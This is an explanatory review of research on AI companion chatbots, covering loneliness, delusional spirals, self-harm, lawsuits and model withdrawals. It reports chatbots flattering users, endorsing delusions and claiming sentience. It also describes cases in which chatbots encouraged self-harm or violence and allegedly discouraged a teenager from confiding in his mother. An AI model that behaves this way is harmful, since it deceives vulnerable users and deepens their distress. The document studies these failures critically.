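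People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that having few friends mattered less for the well-being of people who used chatbots this way, which counts against the idea that companions are a good substitute for friends. But this too is a comparison between different people at one time.

Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* says that people with small social networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. The survey can't show this because it didn't measure the same people's loneliness before and after.

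### Before and after Replika

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". They collected each user's posts from the year before and the year after that user first posted in a Replika community. They presented the work in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction.

The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to use Replika, so they ran a quasi-experiment with two comparison groups. One group posted in communities about Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, and the other in general communities about films or cute animals. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, and then compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657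 assistant users and 6,770 general users.

Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the Replika users' change. This removes the effect of any stable difference between the groups, such as Replika users always having been lonelier, and of trends that affect both groups equally.

Software trained on posts from a loneliness forum estimated how much of each person's writing expressed loneliness. On the researchers' measure of change, Replika users scored 0.03, assistant users −0.47 and general users −0.30. Replika users' language hardly became lonelier, and most of the gap arose because the comparison groups' language became less lonely.

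Replika may have stopped people from recovering as others did, but matching alone can produce the same pattern. To resemble Replika users, comparison users had to write in an unusually lonely way during the first year. If some of them were having a bad year, their language would return to normal in the second, while people with more lasting loneliness would change less.

More worryingly, suicidal language increased among Replika users (0.12) but decreased in both comparison groups (−0.10 and −0.17). Other changes were more positive or hard to interpret. Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, including grief.

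All of these results are based on the language people used, not on diagnoses. Joining a Replika community gives people a new reason to write about loneliness, and the researchers collected entire Reddit histories, including posts in those communities. A post about how Replika had eased someone's loneliness might therefore count as lonely language.

Timing is another problem, because people may have started using Replika before they posted about it, and something else may have happened around the same time. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed users, who often said they had turned to companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Difference-in-differences can't separate the effects of such events from Replika's if the events affect only one group. If someone's partner left in March and they joined a Replika forum in April, their posts would probably become sadder whether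 or not Replika did any harm.

*AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, calls the study one of the first to examine the long-term effects causally. It also reports the researchers' own, more accurate view that the findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support helps or harms people.

### Do companions replace human contact?

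Dana might spend an hour with Tomas that she would otherwise have spent with her sister. Researchers call this social displacement. It could explain how a companion might relieve loneliness each evening but make someone lonelier over a year.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom responded to a follow-up about a year later. Many participants were probably also in the same team's earlier study, because both studies used the same recruitment site and criteria. The two studies therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

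The second survey lets the researchers adjust for earlier well-being. It also shows that chatbot use tends to persist and sometimes becomes more personal. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for their earlier companionship use.

The researchers propose that continued use leads to less time with other people, which then lowers well-being. In their analysis, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of the proposed pathway:

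0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

This effect is very small, although it might be larger for people who have almost replaced their friends with a chatbot. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later once the analysis accounted for earlier well-being and later use.

The biggest weakness is that the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that chatbot use came before any drop in contact. If Dana's sister moved abroad, Dana might see fewer people, chat more with Tomas and feel less happy. The researchers would count this as evidence for displacement, even though the move had reduced her contact with people.

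The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because many had left the recruitment site. People who were less happy or used chatbots less intensively at the start were more likely to return. The researchers corrected for these and other differences, but only where they had measured them.

Other evidence on displacement is mixed. In the ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI, people who chatted more also socialised less, but the researchers didn't assign how long anyone chatted. In the trial that compared Replika with word games, Replika had no significant effect on people's relationships. A 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that chatbot use makes them lonelier (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

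Displacement also seems to depend on whether people use a companion in place of friends or to get closer to them. One of the users Yuan and colleagues interviewed no longer saw a need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." The same person had tried to put people first but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting. Another user, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, picked a fictional character who resembled the friend and practised what to say to her.

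### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure how people feel after a chat and others measure how their lives are going. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about life in general. Yutong Zhang compares chatbot companionship to a "social snack", and a snack does relieve hunger, even if it is a poor substitute for dinner. The type of well-being matters too. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* distinguishes psychological well-being, such as positive emotions and self-esteem, from social well-being, which includes the quality of face-to-face relationships. For example, a user could become calmer and more confident while seeing less of her sister.

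The studies also involve different people. Participants in the loneliness experiments chatted because researchers paid them to, while Character.AI and Replika users had chosen their apps, often for reasons related to how they already felt. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the experiments, the loneliest participants benefited most. But people with high loneliness scores have the most room to improve, and unusually high scores tend to fall when researchers measure them again. The result may therefore overstate how much companions help lonely people, who are the most likely to want one.

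Whether a companion helps also depends on what it replaces. Fifteen minutes with Jessie, the companion in the loneliness experiments, was better than 15 minutes of doing nothing, and many lonely people do have evenings with nothing to do. Time with Jessie might be much worse than an evening with a friend. In the month-long UK trial, warm chatbots brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health compared with cold ones. Perhaps any chatbot provides some company, or perhaps the relief is too brief to measure after a month.

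The evidence that companions bring brief relief comes from randomised experiments, so it is stronger than the evidence that they cause lasting harm. Lasting harm may still be likely, because nobody has run an experiment long enough to show whether a year with a companion leaves people with fewer friends. Such an experiment would need a comparison group that spent the year without one.

### Is lower well-being a sign of manipulation?

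If companions lowered well-being, that alone wouldn't show that they manipulate people, because they can harm someone without exploiting or bypassing that person's judgement. For example, Tomas could displace Dana's sister just by being good company at the hours when she used to phone.

A companion could also manipulate someone whose well-being is improving. If Tomas comforted Dana every evening and then used what she had confided to sell her a subscription she didn't need, her well-being score might still go up. Feeling heard seems to be a large part of why companions relieve loneliness, and it could also make people more willing to follow a companion's advice. Real improvements in users' mood therefore don't show that a company treats them fairly.

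To connect the two, researchers would need to vary the companion's influence. They could randomly assign existing users to a companion that supports their plans to see friends or to one that is equally warm but never mentions those plans, then measure how often they meet anyone. If the supportive version led to more contact, this would show that a companion's words can affect users' social lives, but not that any company uses that influence to keep people at home. To show that, researchers would need evidence of what existing companions say when users mention their friends, and whether those replies change what users do.

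## What is known about delusion and self-harm after long conversations?

The most serious harms that people have linked to chatbots are delusions and suicide. A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build and reinforce a false belief over a long exchange. Most of the detailed evidence about these spirals comes from conversations that people handed over because the conversations had ended badly. This evidence shows what chatbots write to people who are losing touch with reality, but not how often this happens, and it's rarely enough to determine whether the chatbot caused it.

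### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada, spent three weeks in intense conversation with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, "Chronoarithmics". For years before that, he had used ChatGPT as little more than a search engine. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) analyses the exchanges, which the *New York Times* had reported, as literary scholars would analyse a story.

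They argue that chatbots draw on "masterplots", familiar story templates that come with ready-made roles. In their reading, ChatGPT brought in a new one each time Brooks had doubts:

- When Brooks doubted his ideas because he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT mentioned Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci and criticised formal education. This is the story of the lone inventor.
- When he wanted proof of real-world uses, ChatGPT ran simulations that supposedly showed the mathematics could break standard encryption. It urged him to warn people, which made him the hero of a techno-thriller.
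- When government agencies and security companies didn't react, ChatGPT told him that at least one national security agency was probably watching him. The lack of a reply now looked like evidence of a conspiracy.

Brooks was always the hero, and ChatGPT his loyal and brilliant helper. He named it Lawrence because it seemed to have the personality of a British butler, and he compared it to the AI assistant in the *Iron Man* films. Roine and colleagues liken the pattern to the "yes, and" rule of improvised theatre, in which actors accept whatever a partner offers and add to it. They call the chatbot's version "yes, and yes" because it only agreed, without the resistance and tension that actors also create.

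They give two reasons why Brooks lost his critical distance. First, people who tell a story usually finish it and then say what it meant, but this one never reached an ending, such as a celebrated breakthrough, a saved world or an exposed conspiracy. Brooks therefore had no natural moment to look back and ask whether it made sense. Second, he judged what Lawrence wrote partly by whether it suited the characters. Readers of novels do this too, because the sentences in a novel don't have to be literally true, but they know they are reading a novel.

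I think "lost" is slightly too strong, because Brooks kept asking for reality checks, though he made the mistake of asking Lawrence for them. He broke out of the delusion after turning to Google's Gemini, which he used for work. Gemini told him that he had seen how a language model can generate convincing but false narratives. When he confronted Lawrence, it agreed that "a lot of what we built was simulated".

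Roine and colleagues also think the chatbot used these plots to keep Brooks coming back, but a transcript can't show that. A model might write the same plots without being trained to prolong conversations, because it has learned from thousands of adventure stories and tends to agree with users because people approve of agreement. Brooks now advocates for the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and Roine and colleagues acknowledge that he has probably selected passages that support his views.

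### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some answered a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, that asked for volunteers who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, with help from people including Brooks. Journalists had already written about several of them.

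The study included only logs that seemed to show delusions, so every participant showed signs of delusional thinking. The sample therefore can't show what proportion of chatbot users become delusional.

The logs also vary widely in size. One person contributed 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, while five people contributed one conversation each. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. When the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users.

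Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. Six developed rituals, such as a special greeting to check that the chatbot was still "theirs". Four thought they had supernatural powers, and three thought someone was watching them.

To count such patterns, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. They started with themes they had noticed in the logs, consulted clinical questionnaires and cut an initial list of 53 codes down to the final 28. A Gemini model then scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three previous messages as context. The researchers checked 20 messages per code by hand. The table gives some of the results, averaged so that each participant counts equally.

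| Code | Average share of messages | Flagged messages that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot says the user or the chat has grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
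| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% of user messages | 10 of 13 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The checks are small, but they suggest that some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Humans nearly always agreed when the model flagged a claim of sentience. They usually disagreed when it flagged "grand significance", so that rate is probably too high. The rate of delusional user messages is less reliable than the first figure but more reliable than the second.

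Even accurate rates would be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Chatbots also encourage people who ask for help with a spreadsheet, and Cheng and colleagues found that models endorse ordinary users' actions more often than humans do. Claims of sentience stand out more, because developers train most general-purpose assistants not to make them. The chatbot made such claims repeatedly in all but one of the 19 logs.

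### Romance, sentience and long conversations

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. After a user expressed such interest, the chatbot's odds of expressing romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and its odds of claiming sentience were 3.9 times the usual odds. The chatbot was also more likely to claim sentience when users treated it as a person (2.3 times the odds).

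These figures show that romance and claims of sentience occur together, but not that a user's message produced either. The pattern looks like a chatbot returning a user's affection, and the logs contain many examples of that, but the "usual odds" are calculated from all the conversations, including those about physics or inventions. Romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations, so any message in such a conversation is more likely than average to have a romantic message nearby.

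The study is best known for linking these messages to longer conversations. For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

After a message with the code, the rest of the conversation is exp(β₁) times as long as after a message without it. It was more than twice as long after expressions of romantic interest from either side, and over 50% longer after claims of sentience.

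The equation shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but not that romance makes people stay. It compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages there are 500 left, and halfway through one of 20 there are 10, so the number remaining depends mainly on the conversation's total length. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to get round to it. Moore and colleagues present the finding as a correlation in most of the paper, although they write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations.

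One log shows how immersion in fiction might lead to delusion. The user was writing a screenplay, became attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play it. According to the researchers, one participant who began by generating fiction came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. Voinea and colleagues' description of companion fiction as "leaky" fits this well. But nobody measured how absorbed these users were, so we can't tell from the logs whether narrative transportation makes delusions more likely.

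### Replies to people in crisis

In a study of 19 chatbot users, participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or mentioned sources of help in 56%. In about 10%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Users also expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of these cases. It encouraged violence in 33% of them according to the paper's main figure, although one passage gives 17%.

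These percentages come from very few people. Only three participants had sent five or more messages about suicide or self-harm, and only two had sent that many about violence. The researchers checked all of these user messages by hand but used Gemini to classify the chatbot's replies. In their test, humans confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies Gemini had flagged as facilitating self-harm, so the true rate may be well below 10%. Still, a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people should almost never facilitate self-harm, and this one did so at least a few times in a small set of logs.

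### Do newer models behave better?

Most of the logs involve models from 2024 and 2025. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on parts of the conversations of 18 users who had reported delusions and psychological harm. It used 589 passages of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly or, for two of the 16 behaviours tested, had discouraged harm. The new model was given the conversation up to a user's message and wrote the next reply. For the following message, the researchers returned to the original transcript, so the new model's replies could not affect the rest of the conversation. Another AI model judged each reply.

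The table shows how often replies had four of the behaviours. For the first three, lower is better.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85% | 81% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 37% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
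| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 72% | 37% |

GPT-5.4 is a large improvement on GPT-4o, and it almost never endorsed a delusion. But newer models aren't always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had done worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions and relationships, and models of a similar age differ enormously. The tested version of GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and later models may behave differently.

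The comparison with the original chatbots exaggerates the improvement. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did much better when the researchers retested it. They had chosen passages where its behaviour was especially bad, so a second attempt was likely to look better even if the model had not changed. The replay also left out ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which may have made the original replies worse.

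When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to each passage, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. A longer history also made the model more likely to endorse delusions or express attachment. This may be partly because the model copies bad replies in the history. But when the researchers adjusted for how often earlier replies had shown the behaviour, they still found that 100 more messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6.

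A long history may therefore weaken a chatbot's safeguards as well as a user's judgement. This may be part of why Brooks's delusion ended after he started a new conversation with Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same year, endorsed delusions in 60% of its replies when *DelusionEval* placed it in the middle of a delusional spiral, so the new conversation may have mattered more than the change of chatbot.

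The reasoning notes of Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model, suggest that safeguards can fail when a model treats a conversation as fiction. The model often justified its replies as creative writing or role-play. In one case it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the narrative it was "alive" through the user's love. That would be reasonable if the user knew the story was fiction, but these users had come to believe it was real.

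### How common are these conversations?

To estimate how often these harms occur, researchers need to look at ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read ratings and summaries instead of the conversations.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Suppose Dana asks Claude about her sister. Claude could distort her beliefs by declaring that the sister is a narcissist, distort her values by deciding for her whether to forgive, or distort her actions by writing a harsh message that Dana sends without changing a word. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really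 values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For beliefs about reality, they used these levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user or leaves a minor factual error uncorrected |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, fails to challenge misperceptions or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information |

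Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for values and actions were lower, though still above one in 10,000. Moderate cases were much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development.

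At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. This figure may include users who aren't delusional, because the severe level also covers fabricated information, which a healthy user might receive. The ratings are also fairly rough. They fell within one level of a human's rating over 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart.

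The researchers also looked for evidence that conversations had actually affected users. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, including some where users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Another 0.018% showed signs of distorted actions, including some where users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret a chatbot's advice may not return to the chatbot and say so.

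Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is some of the only evidence from real use on whether attachment to a chatbot makes people easier to influence. But it is a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may be both more attached and more easily influenced. The same AI model also rated both the attachment and its apparent effects, so one rating could have affected the other.

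Most conversations that distorted beliefs did so by validating what users already thought, and the problem usually grew as the conversation went on. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

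OpenAI published estimates that count people rather than conversations alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which described changes to how ChatGPT handles distress. The first two figures below come from the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, and the third comes from Dataconomy.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
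|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first number, 560,000 people, is 0.07% of 800 million. OpenAI called conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare", which is true of the percentage, but the number of people is still large.

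Small percentages like these are hard to measure. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. It could also miss people who express themselves indirectly. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Any group of 800 million people would include many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and some users may have found the conversation helpful.

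### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have sued chatbot companies over a relative's suicide. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a legal complaint presents only one side's case. Anyone having thoughts of suicide can contact a local crisis line (988 in the United States).

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. An early headline about the suit contained the phrase "addictive and manipulative", a claim about how the product works in general, not just about one bad reply.

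The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Roine and colleagues examined it along with four others about men and teenage boys who died that year. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT persuaded them to end their lives, isolated them from family and friends, and kept them from getting professional help.

The quotations in the complaints suggest how an immersive conversation could contribute to isolation. ChatGPT repeatedly assured users that it was there and listening, as if it were in the room. It thanked Raine for trusting it with something nobody else knew. When he wrote that he wanted to tell his mother how he felt, it allegedly advised him not to for now. He most needed to be urged to tell her, as a friend who promised to listen might have done.

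Roine and colleagues compare this pattern to grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust and separates the child from other people. They suggest that ChatGPT may have learned the pattern from examples in its training data. The comparison describes how the messages might feel to a teenager, but a groomer has a purpose, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT had one. Lawyers chose the quotations, so they don't show how typical these replies were. In the 19 users' logs, chatbots discouraged self-harm in some replies and failed to do so in others, so a full transcript could contain both kinds of reply.

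A full transcript could prove what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently. Roine and colleagues say they don't try to determine whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

Outside court, the companies have responded with changes to their products. In August 2025 OpenAI described plans that included referring users to crisis lines, and Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended role-play for under-18s. A company can make such changes without accepting that its product caused a death. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often deny optimising their products for time spent using them, which is relevant to claims that the products are designed to be addictive.

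The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. In June 2026, a mother alleged that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In one week that October, eight US states sued OpenAI and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

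More lawsuits don't necessarily mean more evidence. The eight states' allegations are better treated as one set than as eight, because the states coordinated their complaints, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages. Publicity about one case can also lead other families to recognise similarities to their own.

### Is "AI psychosis" the right name?

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", but this isn't a diagnosis. Psychosis usually involves other symptoms besides delusions, such as hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, or difficulty functioning. Moore and colleagues, whose team included a psychiatrist, prefer "AI delusions" because the term describes a symptom without implying an illness. Their participants hadn't provided official diagnoses, so a more specific term would have been a guess.

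Clinicians also disagree about whether the phenomenon is new. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard wrote in 2023 that he was "convinced" that chatbots would contribute to delusions in people prone to psychosis. He imagined, for example, a person who stays up all night with a chatbot and develops a plan to save the planet, which is similar to what happened to Brooks two years later. In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported on one patient, whose case they called "new-onset AI-associated psychosis". But the title of a commentary by Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson calls AI psychosis "not a new threat" and refers to lessons from delusions induced by earlier media.

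Technology has long appeared in delusions. In 1919 Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in some cases through invisible wires. Unlike that machine, a chatbot can reply, confirming a suspicion, adding details to it and suggesting what to do next. It may therefore have more influence than precedents with older technology suggest.

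"AI psychosis" sounds like an illness that AI causes, whereas "AI-associated" leaves the cause open. A term that is too broad could also lead people to treat an unusual hobby or intense role-play as a disease.

### Cause, trigger or coincidence?

A chatbot could plausibly cause delusions in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, because people normally test strange ideas on others who may object, and a sycophantic chatbot seldom does. Kartik Chandra and colleagues have shown in a simulation that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral, but the simulation does not show that this happens to real people.

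A chatbot could instead trigger or worsen an illness in someone who is already vulnerable, as Østergaard expected. Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric patients' notes and found 38 people whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had.

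The logs also contain hints that many of the 19 users were vulnerable. The Gemini model found that 15 repeatedly mentioned having a mental disorder, or believing they had one, and that 16 repeatedly described feeling isolated. But when humans checked 10 of the mentions of a disorder, they confirmed only 6, and such statements don't show whether the problem began before the person started using the chatbot.

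Finally, the timing could be a coincidence. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year (an invented figure), 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many would have talked to it shortly beforehand, and some would have made it part of their delusion, as earlier patients did with machines and wires.

The length of the conversations isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Mania gives people more energy, grandiose ideas and less need for sleep, so someone who is becoming manic might send a chatbot thousands of messages about a great discovery. In that case, the long conversation would be a symptom of the illness. It could also make the illness worse, which could in turn prolong the conversation.

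I find the trigger explanation the most convincing for most known cases, but the evidence is too thin to rule out the others. Coincidence alone doesn't explain the content of the logs, in which chatbots endorsed and extended users' delusions. *DelusionEval* also shows that these replies were avoidable, since some models responded far more sensibly to the same messages. It doesn't show that better replies would have kept anyone well, but people who are already ill have an even greater need for chatbots that don't reinforce their delusions, for example by telling them that a security agency is watching them.

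## What happens when a companion is changed, withdrawn or sold?

Some newer models respond to delusions and thoughts of self-harm much better than older ones, so replacing the model behind a chatbot can protect its users, but it can also take away something they love. The model behind Tomas runs on the company's computers, so the company can make him colder, charge more for him or switch him off. The company also keeps what Dana has told him. A human friend can change or leave too, but normally nobody else can rewrite a friend's personality overnight.

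Some companies already charge for the relationship itself. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes a Replika subscription that cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life and let users choose a relationship status, such as friend, partner or spouse.

A company can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might do this when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

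### Replika's 2023 update

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. When users flirted, their companions now replied "let's change the subject" instead of flirting back as they used to.

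De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify the emotions in them. After the update, negative posts rose from an average of 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Some of this was ordinary consumer anger, since posts containing the word "refund" went from 3 to 321. But when the researchers read 100 of the posts labelled sad, 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the user's Replika. Posts with phrases such as "I want to die" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

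The removal probably caused the reaction on Reddit, because the share of negative posts did not rise at the same time of year in 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. It's harder to tell how many users grieved, because upset people have more reason to post and may post repeatedly.

De Freitas and his colleagues have since published a larger analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*. It covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, the Replika change and ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025. The move to GPT-5 reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering.

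| Share of posts | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative, after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Mentioned mental health, among posts about attachment-related loss | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". The stronger reaction to Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships. But the size of the increase in negative posts depends on the researchers' methods. The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply that about 25% of Replika posts were already negative before the update, rather than 13%, presumably because the researchers selected or classified posts differently.

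The mental health figures are based on counts of words such as "depressed", not diagnoses, and they apply only to people already writing about a loss. De Freitas also acknowledges he can't tell how much of the reaction comes from the apps' design and how much from the kind of people who use them, who may have fewer friends offline.

### Does it help to bring the old version back?

On March 24, 2023, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their original companions. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update to their own companion. For some, the imagined update made the companion cold and rejecting, and for others it changed nothing. Half of the users also read that the company would let them return to the old version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, out of 100.

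| Imagined update | No option to return | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| The companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| The companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to get the old companion back reduced mourning for one that had turned cold, but people still expected to mourn it more than twice as much as one that had stayed the same. They had only read about the option, so actually getting the companion back might help more. Among people whose companion had not changed, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

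Users can experience even an improvement to their companion as a loss. In another experiment, 302 users imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language, that it could now talk to over 8,000 other people at once and be in love with 600 of them, or that nothing had changed. Expected mourning was 21 for better language, 40 for talking to and loving others, and 14 for no change. Companies already run one model for many users at once, so the second scenario may have upset people partly by reminding them how these products work.

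### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After protests, it restored the model within days. The final withdrawal came on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI (2026) announced it. One reason the company gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, this could still have been several hundred thousand people.

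*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." To this user, another model with the same name and instructions would not have been Rui.

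Wu followed the protest until March 2026, using a language model to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% cited the style or quality of its replies, and 29% cited users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons. Only about 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

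These posts come from campaigners, since people who switched happily had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. The studies therefore show why some people objected, but not how common such attachment was among ChatGPT users.

Many users also objected to having no say. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts with words like "forced" or "imposed" made claims about rights or choice, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language, although the first group had only 31 posts. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups. Users had advance notice of the final withdrawal, but posting still peaked around it.

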